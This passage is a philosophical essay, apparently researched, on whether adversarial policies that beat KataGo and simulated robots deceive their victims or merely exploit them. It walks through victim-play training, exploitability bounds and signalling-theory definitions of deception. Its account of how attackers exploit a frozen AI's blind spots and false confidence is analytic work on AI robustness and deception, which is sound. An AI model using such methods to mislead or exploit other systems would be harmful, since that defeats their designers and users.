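# Whether an adversarial policy deceives its victim or merely exploits it

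## Adversarial policies and what it means to exploit a victim

An adversarial policy is a game-playing agent trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, which has already finished training. It acts inside the game like any other player and cannot tamper with the victim's inputs or code. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes the best-known case, an attacker that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings well beyond any human player. The attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Yet for most of a typical game that KataGo loses to it, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent.

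One could describe the attacker as deceiving KataGo. It seems just as accurate to say that KataGo has a weakness in its play, and that training produced an attacker that wins by exploiting it. What evidence would distinguish these descriptions, and could both be true of the same game?

### How the players work

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. Given the state of the game, it returns an action or, more often, a probability for each available action. In the robot and Go experiments, the policy is mostly a neural network, which training adjusts using a reward, a number the designers assign to outcomes. The attackers' reward in those experiments depends almost entirely on who won.

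The usual way to train a strong player is self-play, in which the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself and learns from the results. KataGo learned this way. Its network has two outputs that matter here: a policy head, which gives a probability for every possible next move, and a value head, which estimates from the current position how likely KataGo is to win. The value head learns by predicting the winners of self-play games. So its evaluation is, strictly speaking, an estimate of who wins when something like KataGo sits on both sides of the board. (The attacker is not much like KataGo.)

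KataGo also searches. Before each move it grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and the number of positions it examines is its number of visits. When it is KataGo's turn at a position *x* in the tree, the search steps to whichever next position *c* maximises

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over the positions already examined from *c* onwards, $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $S$ is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with high value estimates so far, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have been examined little. At the opponent's turns, the search looks for the lowest value instead, and it uses KataGo's own policy head to predict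 likely replies. KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

More visits make a stronger player. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional with no search, and better than any human above about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 points above the best human on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for such games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on defended versions of KataGo, sets the superhuman threshold lower, at 64 visits. These estimates assume that rating gaps add up along a chain of opponents, which the attack shows is not always true. Still, nobody seriously doubts that KataGo beats professionals.

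### Freezing the victim

The training method predates the Go work. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set it out for simulated robots that compete in pairs. They begin with a two-player Markov game

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu))$$

where $\alpha$ marks the attacker and $\nu$ the victim. $S$ is the set of states (not the visit count above), $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each player, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are their rewards. The function $T$ takes a state and one action from each player and returns a probability distribution over the next state.

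Learning in such a game is awkward when both sides learn at once, because an action that works today may fail tomorrow against an improved opponent. Now fix the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. Whenever the game is in state $s$, the victim's action $a_\nu$ is simply a random draw from $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and the attacker's designers can fold that draw into the rules of the world:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

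What remains is $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, a Markov decision process, which is the standard form of a one-player learning problem. The victim has become part of the environment, on the same footing as gravity or friction. The attacker's training then looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that $R'_\alpha$ gives at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

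The attacker has no access to the victim's weights, so it can't write down $T_\alpha$ and solve the problem analytically, and must learn by trial and error. Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 percent as many as the victims were trained for. They gave it a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

Wang and colleagues call their Go version victim-play. The attacker plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat the victim, not to copy it. Unlike in the robot experiments, the attacker can also run the victim's network on any position, and its search uses this to predict KataGo's replies. A randomly initialised network loses nearly every game against a strong opponent and so has little to learn from, so they started training against early, weak versions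 of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

The method produced two attackers. The pass attacker gets a searchless KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while the scoring rules put the attacker ahead. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then patched KataGo against this attack and trained again, producing the cyclic attacker, which took 14 percent. Against the cyclic attacker, KataGo builds a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker surrounds and captures.

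Freezing the victim is a realistic assumption because developers commonly deploy trained systems with fixed weights. A frozen victim never learns from a loss, so an exploit that works once will work again in the next game. The equations don't distinguish deception from other ways of exploiting the victim, because no term in them refers to the victim's evaluation. A policy that wins by making that evaluation less accurate earns the same reward as one that wins by reaching positions the victim plays badly.

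### Exploitation and exploitability

To exploit an opponent is to gain from its errors more than sound play would yield against a sound opponent. Game theory makes this exact. A two-player zero-sum game has a minimax value *v*, the expected payoff that a player can guarantee however well the other side plays, and to which a sound opponent can hold that player. The exploitability of a policy, as Wang and colleagues define it, is the amount by which a best response to that policy exceeds the minimax value:

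$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v$$

with $u_\alpha$ the attacker's expected payoff. Take rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts 1, a loss −1, and the value is 0. Suppose someone plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. That is the opponent's exploitability, and nobody had to hide anything to collect it.

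In a game the size of Go, with about 10<sup>172</sup> possible states, nobody can compute the most that an opponent could gain against a given agent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training an approximate best response by search and reinforcement learning. The method learned to exploit an agent of the AlphaZero type, the family of self-play programs that KataGo's design builds on. Any attacker trained in this way gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible attacker would do at least as well. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is one half. The cyclic attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least roughly 0.47, where the maximum is 0.5. At ten million visits per move, which takes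 over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

Trained agents are normally exploitable. In a test reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers fixed a trained policy on one side of a two-player game and trained an exploiter to play against it. The exploiter eventually won more than half its games against the policies from every method compared, including methods designed for two-player play.

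A player that departs from sound play to exploit one opponent normally becomes exploitable by others. Researchers have studied how to avoid this risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes algorithms by Ganzfried and Sandholm that exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. Adversarial policies are trained without such a safeguard, and they do poorly against other opponents as a result.

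### The circle of winners

A high win rate is not enough to show an attack, because a better Go program would also beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call such a win an attack. They look for a circle of wins that general skill cannot produce, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, also records his wins over the pass attacker by more than 250 points. The team put the cyclic attacker on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank (kyu numbers fall as players improve). The attacker's search still modeled its human opponents as KataGo, which may have weakened its play. The researchers doubt that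 a better model of them would have helped much, because their attackers transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked professional player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying he took the stones because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game." By contrast, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the attack team, studied the cyclic attacker's games and then used its method by hand. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest on the server at the time, and beat it again after giving the bot nine stones. The gap between the two handicaps is enormous, although they are not strictly comparable because the programs are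 some years apart.

KataGo's developer has since added positions from the attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues nonetheless trained a new cyclic attacker that won 56 percent of its games against a network from May 2024, at 65,536 visits. Gleave and colleagues found a similar circle outside Go, among their robots, where a copy of the victim that cannot see the attacker beats it.

The circle of wins rules out the explanation that the attacker is simply the better player, but it doesn't show what kind of weakness the attacker is using. Rock-paper-scissors has the same circular structure, and playing paper against someone who favors rock is not deception.

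### "Trick", "lure", "exploit"

Disputes about deception arise over three kinds of case. In one simulated robot game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker collapses and never stands up, yet it wins 86 percent of the time, against 47 percent for a normal blocker. In Go, attackers play stones that look weak, then win through one huge capture or because the victim passes too early. In the third kind of case, a player feigns weakness. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pool shark who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money.

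The people who built the first two kinds of attacker use mixed language to describe them. Wang and colleagues describe the same games in several ways. In their abstract, the attackers "trick KataGo into making serious blunders"; in a figure caption, the cyclic attacker lures its victim; and in the conclusion, the attackers "exploit blind spots in their victims." *Cyclic attack*, on the project's website, also describes the attacker as tricking the victim. Gleave and colleagues write of exploiting weaknesses in one place and of "confusing the victim" in another. Later writers repeat such language. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states that the Go attackers "simply trick" KataGo.

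Players also talk this way. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie calls the human version of the attack "playing dumb" and says that the AI is deceived by an opponent who seems innocent and unable to play. This is a user-submitted post on a Chinese news portal, so it is not a very reliable source.

I would not read a theory into any of this.

"Trick" is a convenient word for a win that looks absurd to a spectator who can see the danger the victim misses, whether or not the victim's evaluation contained anything false. None of the attack papers defines the word. Ahmadi and colleagues define deceiving someone as causing a false belief, but they too mention manipulating and exploiting an opponent together.

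There is no conflict in that, because exploitation and deception are not rivals. Exploitation concerns how much a player gains, and deception concerns how the gain comes about. The pool shark does both at once, since the bad play creates a false impression and the money comes from the opponent's mistaken response to it. The player who answers too much rock with paper exploits without deceiving. Poker arguably supplies the reverse case: a minimax strategy for poker includes bluffs, yet against a sound opponent it earns no more than the value of the game. Anyone who counts a bluff as deception has found deception without exploitation there. (Ahmadi and colleagues do not count it, and treat minimax play as merely unpredictable.)

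KataGo is therefore exploitable, but whether it is deceived remains open. The attacker may win by means of KataGo's false confidence, or that confidence may only accompany the loss.

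## When a signal counts as deceptive in signalling theory

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. This definition is hard to apply to a game between two programs, because it is unclear whether either has beliefs or intentions. Biologists faced the same difficulty with insects. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that fly towards it. Most people would call this deception, although a firefly presumably forms no plan about what a male will believe. Signalling theory has definitions for such cases that depend only on the receiver's probabilities and both sides' payoffs. If one of them fits adversarial policies, we can determine whether KataGo is deceived by measuring those probabilities and payoffs.

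### Senders and receivers

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the underlying model in *Convention* (1969), and Brian Skyrms extended it in *Signals* (2010) to creatures as simple as bacteria. A sender-receiver game has a set of states $Q$, a set of signals $M$, a set of acts $A$, and a payoff function for each player:

$$\pi_s,\ \pi_r : Q \times A \to \mathbb{R}$$

In a signalling game, nature picks a state at random. The sender observes it and chooses a signal, and the receiver, who observes only the signal, chooses an act. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) gives the example of a wife who tells her husband on the phone whether it is raining where they will meet, so that he knows whether to bring an umbrella. Both gain if he chooses correctly. When interests agree like this, signals that started out arbitrary can become a code.

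A signal carries information about a state if it changes the probability of that state. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, write Skyrms's measure as

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

The result is positive if signal *m* makes state *q* more likely, negative if it makes *q* less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. A signal that doubles a state's probability carries one bit of information in favour of that state.

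Skyrms sets three conditions for deception. First, the signal carries misinformation, meaning that it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Second, the sender benefits from this systematically. Third, the receiver pays for it. The baseline for both benefit and cost is what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state. Write $R(m)$ for the act the receiver performs on seeing *m*, and $B(q)$ for the act that would be best for the receiver in state *q*. Then the second and third conditions are

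$$\pi_s(q, R(m)) > \pi_s(q, B(q)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_r(q, R(m)) < \pi_r(q, B(q))$$

Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, assigns probabilities to the firefly case. A male enters a new patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. Until now only mates have flashed, so a flash raises his probability of a mate to 1. One night a predator flashes. The male's probability for the actual state falls from 1/6 to 0, while his probability for a mate rises from 1/3 to 1, a gain of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. He would have stayed away had he known the truth. The predator gains a meal and the male loses his life, so all three conditions hold.

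### A false state can gain probability while the receiver learns

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that the sender benefits from sending, but they object to how Skyrms defines both "misleading" and "benefits". They first dispute a game that Skyrms offered as an example of deception, which they retell as a story about mating. Females come in three equally common types, and males choose where to mate. Each cell lists the female's payoff first.

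| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and aquatic females send a different one. A male who receives the shared signal does best to go to the beach. When an amphibious female sends it, his probabilities for "terrestrial" and "amphibious" each rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and his probability for "aquatic" falls from 1/3 to 0. The signal has therefore made him more confident in "terrestrial", which is false. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he were fully informed, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's conditions, she has deceived him.

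Fallis and Lewis compare this with a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your probabilities also move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). You now give a higher probability to a cup that is in fact empty, but you have learned something and nobody has misled you. Ruling out a false possibility always raises the probabilities of the others, including the false ones. More strangely, Skyrms's test can count both a signal and a second signal that reverses it as misinformation. Suppose the first state is true and the receiver starts with equal probabilities for all three. A signal that moves the receiver to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) is misinformation, and so is one that then restores the equal probabilities.

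They propose calling a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities, taken as a whole, less accurate. Theorists haven't agreed on how to measure inaccuracy, but the measures they have proposed agree about the shell game and many other cases. One signalling system in the mating game does mislead by this standard. Terrestrial females send one signal seven times in nine and a second signal otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always send a third. When an amphibious female sends the signal typical of terrestrial ones, the male's probabilities for terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic become (7/9, 2/9, 0). His probability for the true state has dropped from 1/3 to 2/9, and the other 7/9 is now on a single false state.

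### Benefit that is only an accident

The benefit condition is meant to separate deception from error. A signal may mislead once by mistake, but it will tend to recur if it benefits the sender. Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's baseline doesn't reliably separate the two, and they build a second game with two equally common types to show this.

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
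| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females send signal 1 with probability 3/4 and signal 3 with probability 1/4. Amphibious females send signals 1 and 2 with probability 3/8 each, and signal 3 with probability 1/4. The male's best reply is dry land to signal 1, water to signal 2 and the beach to signal 3. When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the probability he assigns to her being amphibious falls from 1/2 to 1/3. She gets 4 instead of the 0 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 0 instead of 10. All three of Skyrms's conditions hold again, and this time the signal does mislead the male.

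But she could have sent signal 3, which gives the male no information and earns her 12. Signal 1 earns her less than 4.5, her average payoff across all her signals. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which behaviour with an above-average payoff becomes more common, she would send signal 1 less and less. The strategy as a whole earns females 8.25 on average, more than the 6 they would earn by always revealing their type but much less than the 12 they would earn by always sending the same signal. So unless the females came to the strategy from full honesty, nothing explains why they send the misleading signal, and it could be a mistake that selection hasn't yet removed.

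Fallis and Lewis therefore require a benefit that explains why the signal persists. The signal may be part of an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone, or selection may be making it more common. They also find a case that Skyrms's baseline wrongly excludes. In a third game, the population has only two signals, so some amphibious females have begun to send the terrestrial one. This misleads males, and it spreads because it earns the females 5 against an average of 2.9. But they would have earned 10 from a fully informed male, so by Skyrms's baseline they gain nothing.

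Their account leaves out the receiver's loss because people tell white lies for the listener's good, and because a loss to the receiver does not explain why the sender keeps sending the signal.

This repair leaves a gap that matters for KataGo. In the system where the male ends up at (7/9, 2/9, 0), he goes to the beach, and the female gets 10. In the vaguer system, where both types share one signal and nobody misleads anyone, he also goes to the beach and she also gets 10. The first system therefore contains both misinformation and a benefit, but the misinformation doesn't produce the benefit. A case can thus meet the repaired conditions even if the victim's false confidence doesn't cause its loss.

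### The firefly comes out honest

Measuring accuracy gives an odd result for the original example. Suppose male fireflies adapt, and every predator now flashes just as every mate does. A flash then rules out the empty patch and moves the male from (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), which doubles his probability for a predator. If he has found a predator, his beliefs are now closer to the truth than before the flash, as in the shell game. Fallis and Lewis accept that mimicry misled males when it began but no longer does at equilibrium, and they call the predator sneaky instead.

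Whether a flashing predator misleads the male can depend on how common the mimicry is. With Davis's numbers, if only a quarter of predators flash, an adapted male's probability of a predator falls to 1/9, so a flashing predator still misleads him. If half of them flash, it instead rises slightly, to 1/5, while his probability of a mate rises to 4/5. Measures of inaccuracy then disagree. His accuracy improves under the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability of the true state. But the Brier rule adds up the squared errors over all the states, and by that measure his error grows from 1.06 to 1.28.

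Whether a signal counts as deceptive also depends on how finely one divides the states. If the male distinguishes only "mate" from "no mate", then at full equilibrium a predator's flash lowers his probability for the truth, "no mate", from 2/3 to 1/3, which is misleading on any measure. Similarly, a commenter on Davis's post argues that when people say they are good, the statement makes "evil liar" a little more likely but makes "good" much more likely than "evil" overall, which is often what matters.

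Skyrms and Barrett defend the ordinary verdict in another way. They separate the information a signal carries from its content, and determine the content from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. *Photinus* females and males both gain from finding each other, so the flash means "receptive *Photinus* female", and it is false when a predator sends it, however well the males have adapted. Fallis and Lewis later offered their own account of content in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, and mimicry misleads on that account too.

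Half of this puzzle does not arise when the victim is frozen. Male fireflies can adapt until their responses take the mimicry into account, but KataGo's network does not change after training, so it faces every attack as the males faced the first mimics, before they had adapted. The appeal to content is less useful, because it needs situations in which both sides want the message to get through, and opponents in Go have none.

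### Fair deception, and Sobel's alternatives

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez raises a different worry, that the conditions can label a fair arrangement deceptive. He returns to the first mating game and asks how a designer would serve both sides. The arrangement best for females gives them an average payoff of 10 and males 8.67. The one best for males gives females 4.67 and males 10. A system exactly halfway between the two gives females 7.33 and males 9.33, and each of its three signals leads the male to one of the three places. In this system, terrestrial females send the beach signal 70 percent of the time and amphibious females send it 30 percent of the time.

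When an amphibious female sends the beach signal, the probability the male assigns to the truth falls from 0.33 to 0.30. She gets 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10. The signal meets Skyrms's conditions, and Martínez checks that it also reduces accuracy on the three standard measures. It passes the stricter test of benefit too, since it gives her 10 against an average of 4.4. Martínez objects to inferring manipulation from a single signal when the system it belongs to treats both sides equally well, but he does not reject the definition.

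That seems right, and it supports distinguishing deception from exploitation. But it doesn't show that an adversarial policy isn't deceptive, because when one side's gain is always the other's loss, a misleading signal can't be part of a mutually beneficial arrangement.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, splits up what Skyrms's conditions combine. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state, whatever the audience makes of it. Damage occurs when some other message would have led the receiver to a better decision. Deception concerns beliefs alone. Let $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ be the receiver's beliefs after message *m*. In state $\theta$, *m* is deceptive if the sender had another message *n*, with $\mu(\theta \mid n) > 0$, such that

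$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

for some $p < 1$ and some beliefs $\rho$ that give the true state no probability at all. In words, *m* leaves the receiver with what *n* would have conveyed, diluted with falsehood.

The three do not always occur together. A seller's inflated claims are lies, but they deceive nobody if every buyer discounts them correctly. Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, not with what the receiver believed beforehand. A partial disclosure can therefore deceive even though it informs, if the sender could have disclosed everything.

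On this account, both actions and words can deceive, which makes it more relevant to games like Go. Sobel takes an example from the economists Ettinger and Jehiel, in which two players meet twice in a zero-sum game. The numbers are the amounts Column pays Row.

| Row's move | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 |

Half of all Row players are "coarse" and always play U. The other half are rational, and they also play U in the first round, so a first move of U reveals nothing about Row's type. Column, however, has only a crude picture of rational players, in which they play U half the time. A first move of U therefore raises Column's probability that Row is coarse from 1/2 to 2/3. Column now expects U again with probability 5/6 and plays R, which looks slightly better than L. A rational Row then plays D and earns 7. If Column had kept the probability that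 Row is coarse at 1/2, L would have looked better, and D would have earned Row nothing. Sobel classes the opening U as deceptive and damaging. He also calls it a bluff, meaning a deceptive action that the sender would not choose against a fully informed receiver.

KataGo's model of its opponent is cruder still, since its search predicts the other side's replies with KataGo's own policy head. Column's estimate of Row changes in response to what Row does, while KataGo's search uses the same model of the opponent whatever has happened on the board. Sobel points out that a receiver whose beliefs do not depend on a message cannot be deceived by it. The attacker's moves therefore don't mislead KataGo's search about what kind of player it faces, which the search already had wrong from the start. The moves can, however, change its estimate of who is winning.

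### When every error is the opponent's gain

Go and the robot contests are zero-sum, or close to it, in that one side's win is the other's loss. Put $\pi_s = -\pi_r$ into Skyrms's second and third conditions. The act $B(q)$ is by definition the one that gives the receiver most, so

$$\pi_r(q, R(m)) < \pi_r(q, B(q)) \iff \pi_s(q, R(m)) > \pi_s(q, B(q))$$

In a zero-sum game, the two conditions reduce to one, which is that the receiver did worse than it would have done with full knowledge. Every harmful error meets this condition. A Go player who sees that a group is in danger but picks the wrong move to save it has harmed themselves and benefited the opponent, though nobody misinformed them. The same is true of a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock too often. Benefit and harm therefore cannot distinguish deception from other exploitation in these games.

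Fallis and Lewis's stricter test of benefit also fails to distinguish deception from exploitation. Training makes moves that lead to wins more frequent, so the attacker doesn't play them by accident, whether they mislead the victim or reach positions it handles badly.

The answer therefore depends mainly on whether the signal misinforms. In one respect, this is easier to settle in Go than among fireflies. If the state in question is who will win, there are only two possibilities (leaving draws aside). Any probability the true state loses then goes to the false one, which is less accurate on every measure, so the dispute about accuracy does not arise.

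It is harder to decide whose probabilities to use. Skyrms computes $P(q \mid m)$ from how the sender actually behaves. This matches the expectations of a receiver that has adapted, but a frozen victim's expectations can be very different. By Skyrms's measure, the cyclic attacker's odd-looking stones are informative, because anyone who knew its record would take them as strong evidence that KataGo is about to lose. Yet for most of a typical lost game, KataGo itself rates its chance of winning as high. The attacker can be misinforming its victim only if the probabilities are the receiver's, as they are for Fallis and Lewis.

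Sobel's definition has its own problems when applied to Go. With two states, a message is deceptive whenever another message would have led the receiver to assign a higher probability to the truth. A Go player can have hundreds of legal moves, and all of them would be deceptive except those that leave the opponent's estimate most accurate. Strong, straightforward play would nearly always count as deception. The model also assumes that a message affects the receiver's payoff only through the receiver's response, but a Go move changes the position itself.

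A more useful general result of Sobel's is that there is no deception in the equilibrium of a game of perfect information, meaning one in which nothing is hidden from either player. Go is such a game, since every stone is in plain view. Poker isn't, and Sobel counts its bluffs as deceptive even when both players play soundly. So an attacker can deceive KataGo only by exploiting its failure to work out what the visible position implies.

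### Is a Go move a signal?

The discussion so far has treated the attacker's moves as signals, but Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, gives a reason to doubt that they are. Signalling cannot last when the interests of sender and receiver are completely opposed. The receiver uses an informative signal against the sender, so the sender does better to stop sending it. If the receiver lets the signal guide its behaviour, the sender can exploit that, so the receiver does better to ignore it. At equilibrium, the sender conveys no information and the receiver ignores what it sends. A frozen victim cannot learn to ignore the attacker's moves, so the attacker can keep exploiting its responses, but that doesn't make those moves signals.

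Biologists use a stricter notion of a signal. In a widely used definition that Artiga and Paternotte quote, John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. A cue is something that an organism can learn from but that did not evolve for that purpose. For example, lengthening days are a cue, not a signal, to plants that flower in response to them.

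This definition can be applied to the blocker that collapses in front of a runner if training takes the place of evolution. The blocker's posture alters the runner's behaviour. It also seems to exist because of that effect, since a runner that cannot see the blocker beats it, and training kept the posture because it won. But the posture does not meet the last part of the definition, because the runner's network had finished training before the adversarial blocker existed, and so the posture did not shape the runner's response.

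It is less clear whether a Go move meets even the second part. The cyclic attacker's stones surround and capture a group whether or not KataGo infers anything from them, so training would have kept those moves for the capture alone.

The attacker's moves are better described as cues than as signals. The male firefly's response was shaped by the flashes of real mates, not by the predator's. Female *Photinus* flash in order to be found, so the predator had a genuine signal to copy. KataGo's responses were similarly shaped by stones in general, over many games of self-play, but no opponent in those games placed a stone in order to inform KataGo. It learned to respond to the board much as a plant responds to the length of the day.

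Anyone who still prefers to call the stones signals can apply the accuracy test to the victim's estimate and also require that the error contributed to the loss. They could not say that the attacker lies, because a stone has no accepted meaning that could be false.

If the moves are cues, the signalling definitions don't apply to them, but the measure of information, $I(m,q)$, still does because it requires only probabilities. Artiga and Paternotte note that things which are not signals can therefore carry misinformation too. They call this sense of the word extremely liberal, since any event then carries misinformation about every cause it might have had but didn't. A cue can thus mislead without being deceptive, as when a shadow misleads a driver. To call the attack deception, one needs a definition that distinguishes it from the shadow without relying on signals, and Artiga and Paternotte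 look for one in the function of a deceptive trait.

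## Definitions that rest on function or intention

A shadow on the road can mislead a driver without deceiving them. On the traditional definition, which Carson defends in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, this is because deception requires intention. Biologists mostly define deception without intention, and writers on AI have used both kinds of definition.

### The traditional analysis

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false, and leave intention out. James Edwin Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* why many philosophers find this too wide. It makes a deceiver of a white object that looks red in a certain light, and of a person who passes on an honest mistake. The definition that Mahon treats as traditional adds that the deceiver causes the false belief intentionally, and knows or believes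 it to be false. (Mahon's own version also requires the deceiver to work by supplying evidence for the falsehood.)

Deception under this definition doesn't require words. Someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief, deceives the thief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives feints in sport as another example of deceiving by action, so a move in a game could qualify too. The victim can be anything that can have beliefs, not only a human. But the attempt has to succeed, so a feint that fools nobody doesn't count as deception.

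Some of the amendments philosophers have proposed matter for games. Carson argues that deceivers need not believe the falsehood to be false, as long as they don't believe it to be true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe and convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. This makes it slightly easier to count a policy network as a deceiver, since it may have no beliefs, but the definition still requires an intention.

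Carson also counts it as deception to cause someone to persist in a false belief. KataGo may overrate its position before the attacker does anything unusual, and an attack could work by avoiding moves that would correct this estimate.

Philosophers dispute whether keeping someone from learning a truth counts as deceiving them. For example, you might hide part of a newspaper so that a friend won't read about an earthquake. Mahon doubts that this is deception, because ignorance differs from error. That distinction is hard to apply to KataGo, because its value head always outputs a probability of winning, so if it fails to detect that a group of KataGo's stones is doomed, its estimate will be too high.

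The traditional definition of deception requires intention, so if trained networks have no intentions, no adversarial policy has ever deceived its victim, however it played. The definition excludes the firefly for the same reason, which makes it too narrow for biologists.

### Function in place of intention

Dropping the intention requirement doesn't work either. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give predator alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant animals and gives the caller access to food. A capuchin may also give the call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator. The listeners are equally misinformed in both cases, but only the first is deception. Artiga and Paternotte see a dilemma for accounts of human deception, which exclude most animals if they require intention and can't separate deception from error if they don't.

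Most biologists fill the gap with benefit and harm, as Skyrms does. Artiga and Paternotte use function instead. They adopt the etiological theory, on which the function of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is the function. Their definition says that a state *M* is deceptive if and only if:

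1. *M* has the etiological function of causing a misinformative state, or of preventing the acquisition of a particular piece of information; and
2. *M* leads to a misinformative state.

The first condition excludes mistaken alarm calls. Such calls exist because they were right often enough to be useful, so one that misinforms is failing at its function. The second condition keeps "deceive" a success verb, as in the traditional account.

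In this theory, intention is one source of functions among others. A screwdriver has its function because somebody designed it to drive screws, and a lie has the function of misleading because the speaker meant it to mislead. In the firefly, the function comes from natural selection. A trained policy could get functions from what its designers wanted or from what training reinforced. The Go attackers' designers wanted them to win, so if any of the attackers' moves have the function of misleading, that function probably came from training.

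Because functions depend on history, one move can count as deception while an identical move does not. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse an existing call. They classify this misuse as a collective error because its effect did not cause it to spread. By the same logic, an untrained network that misled KataGo with a lucky sequence of moves would not be deceiving it, while a trained network playing the same sequence might be.

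Artiga and Paternotte argue that recent selection is enough to give a deceptive trait a function, borrowing Godfrey-Smith's view that a function is whatever explains a trait's recent maintenance. They are replying to the objection that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire functions, because victims keep evolving defences. The objection does not apply to a frozen victim, which cannot evolve defences.

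### Why signals, benefit and harm drop out

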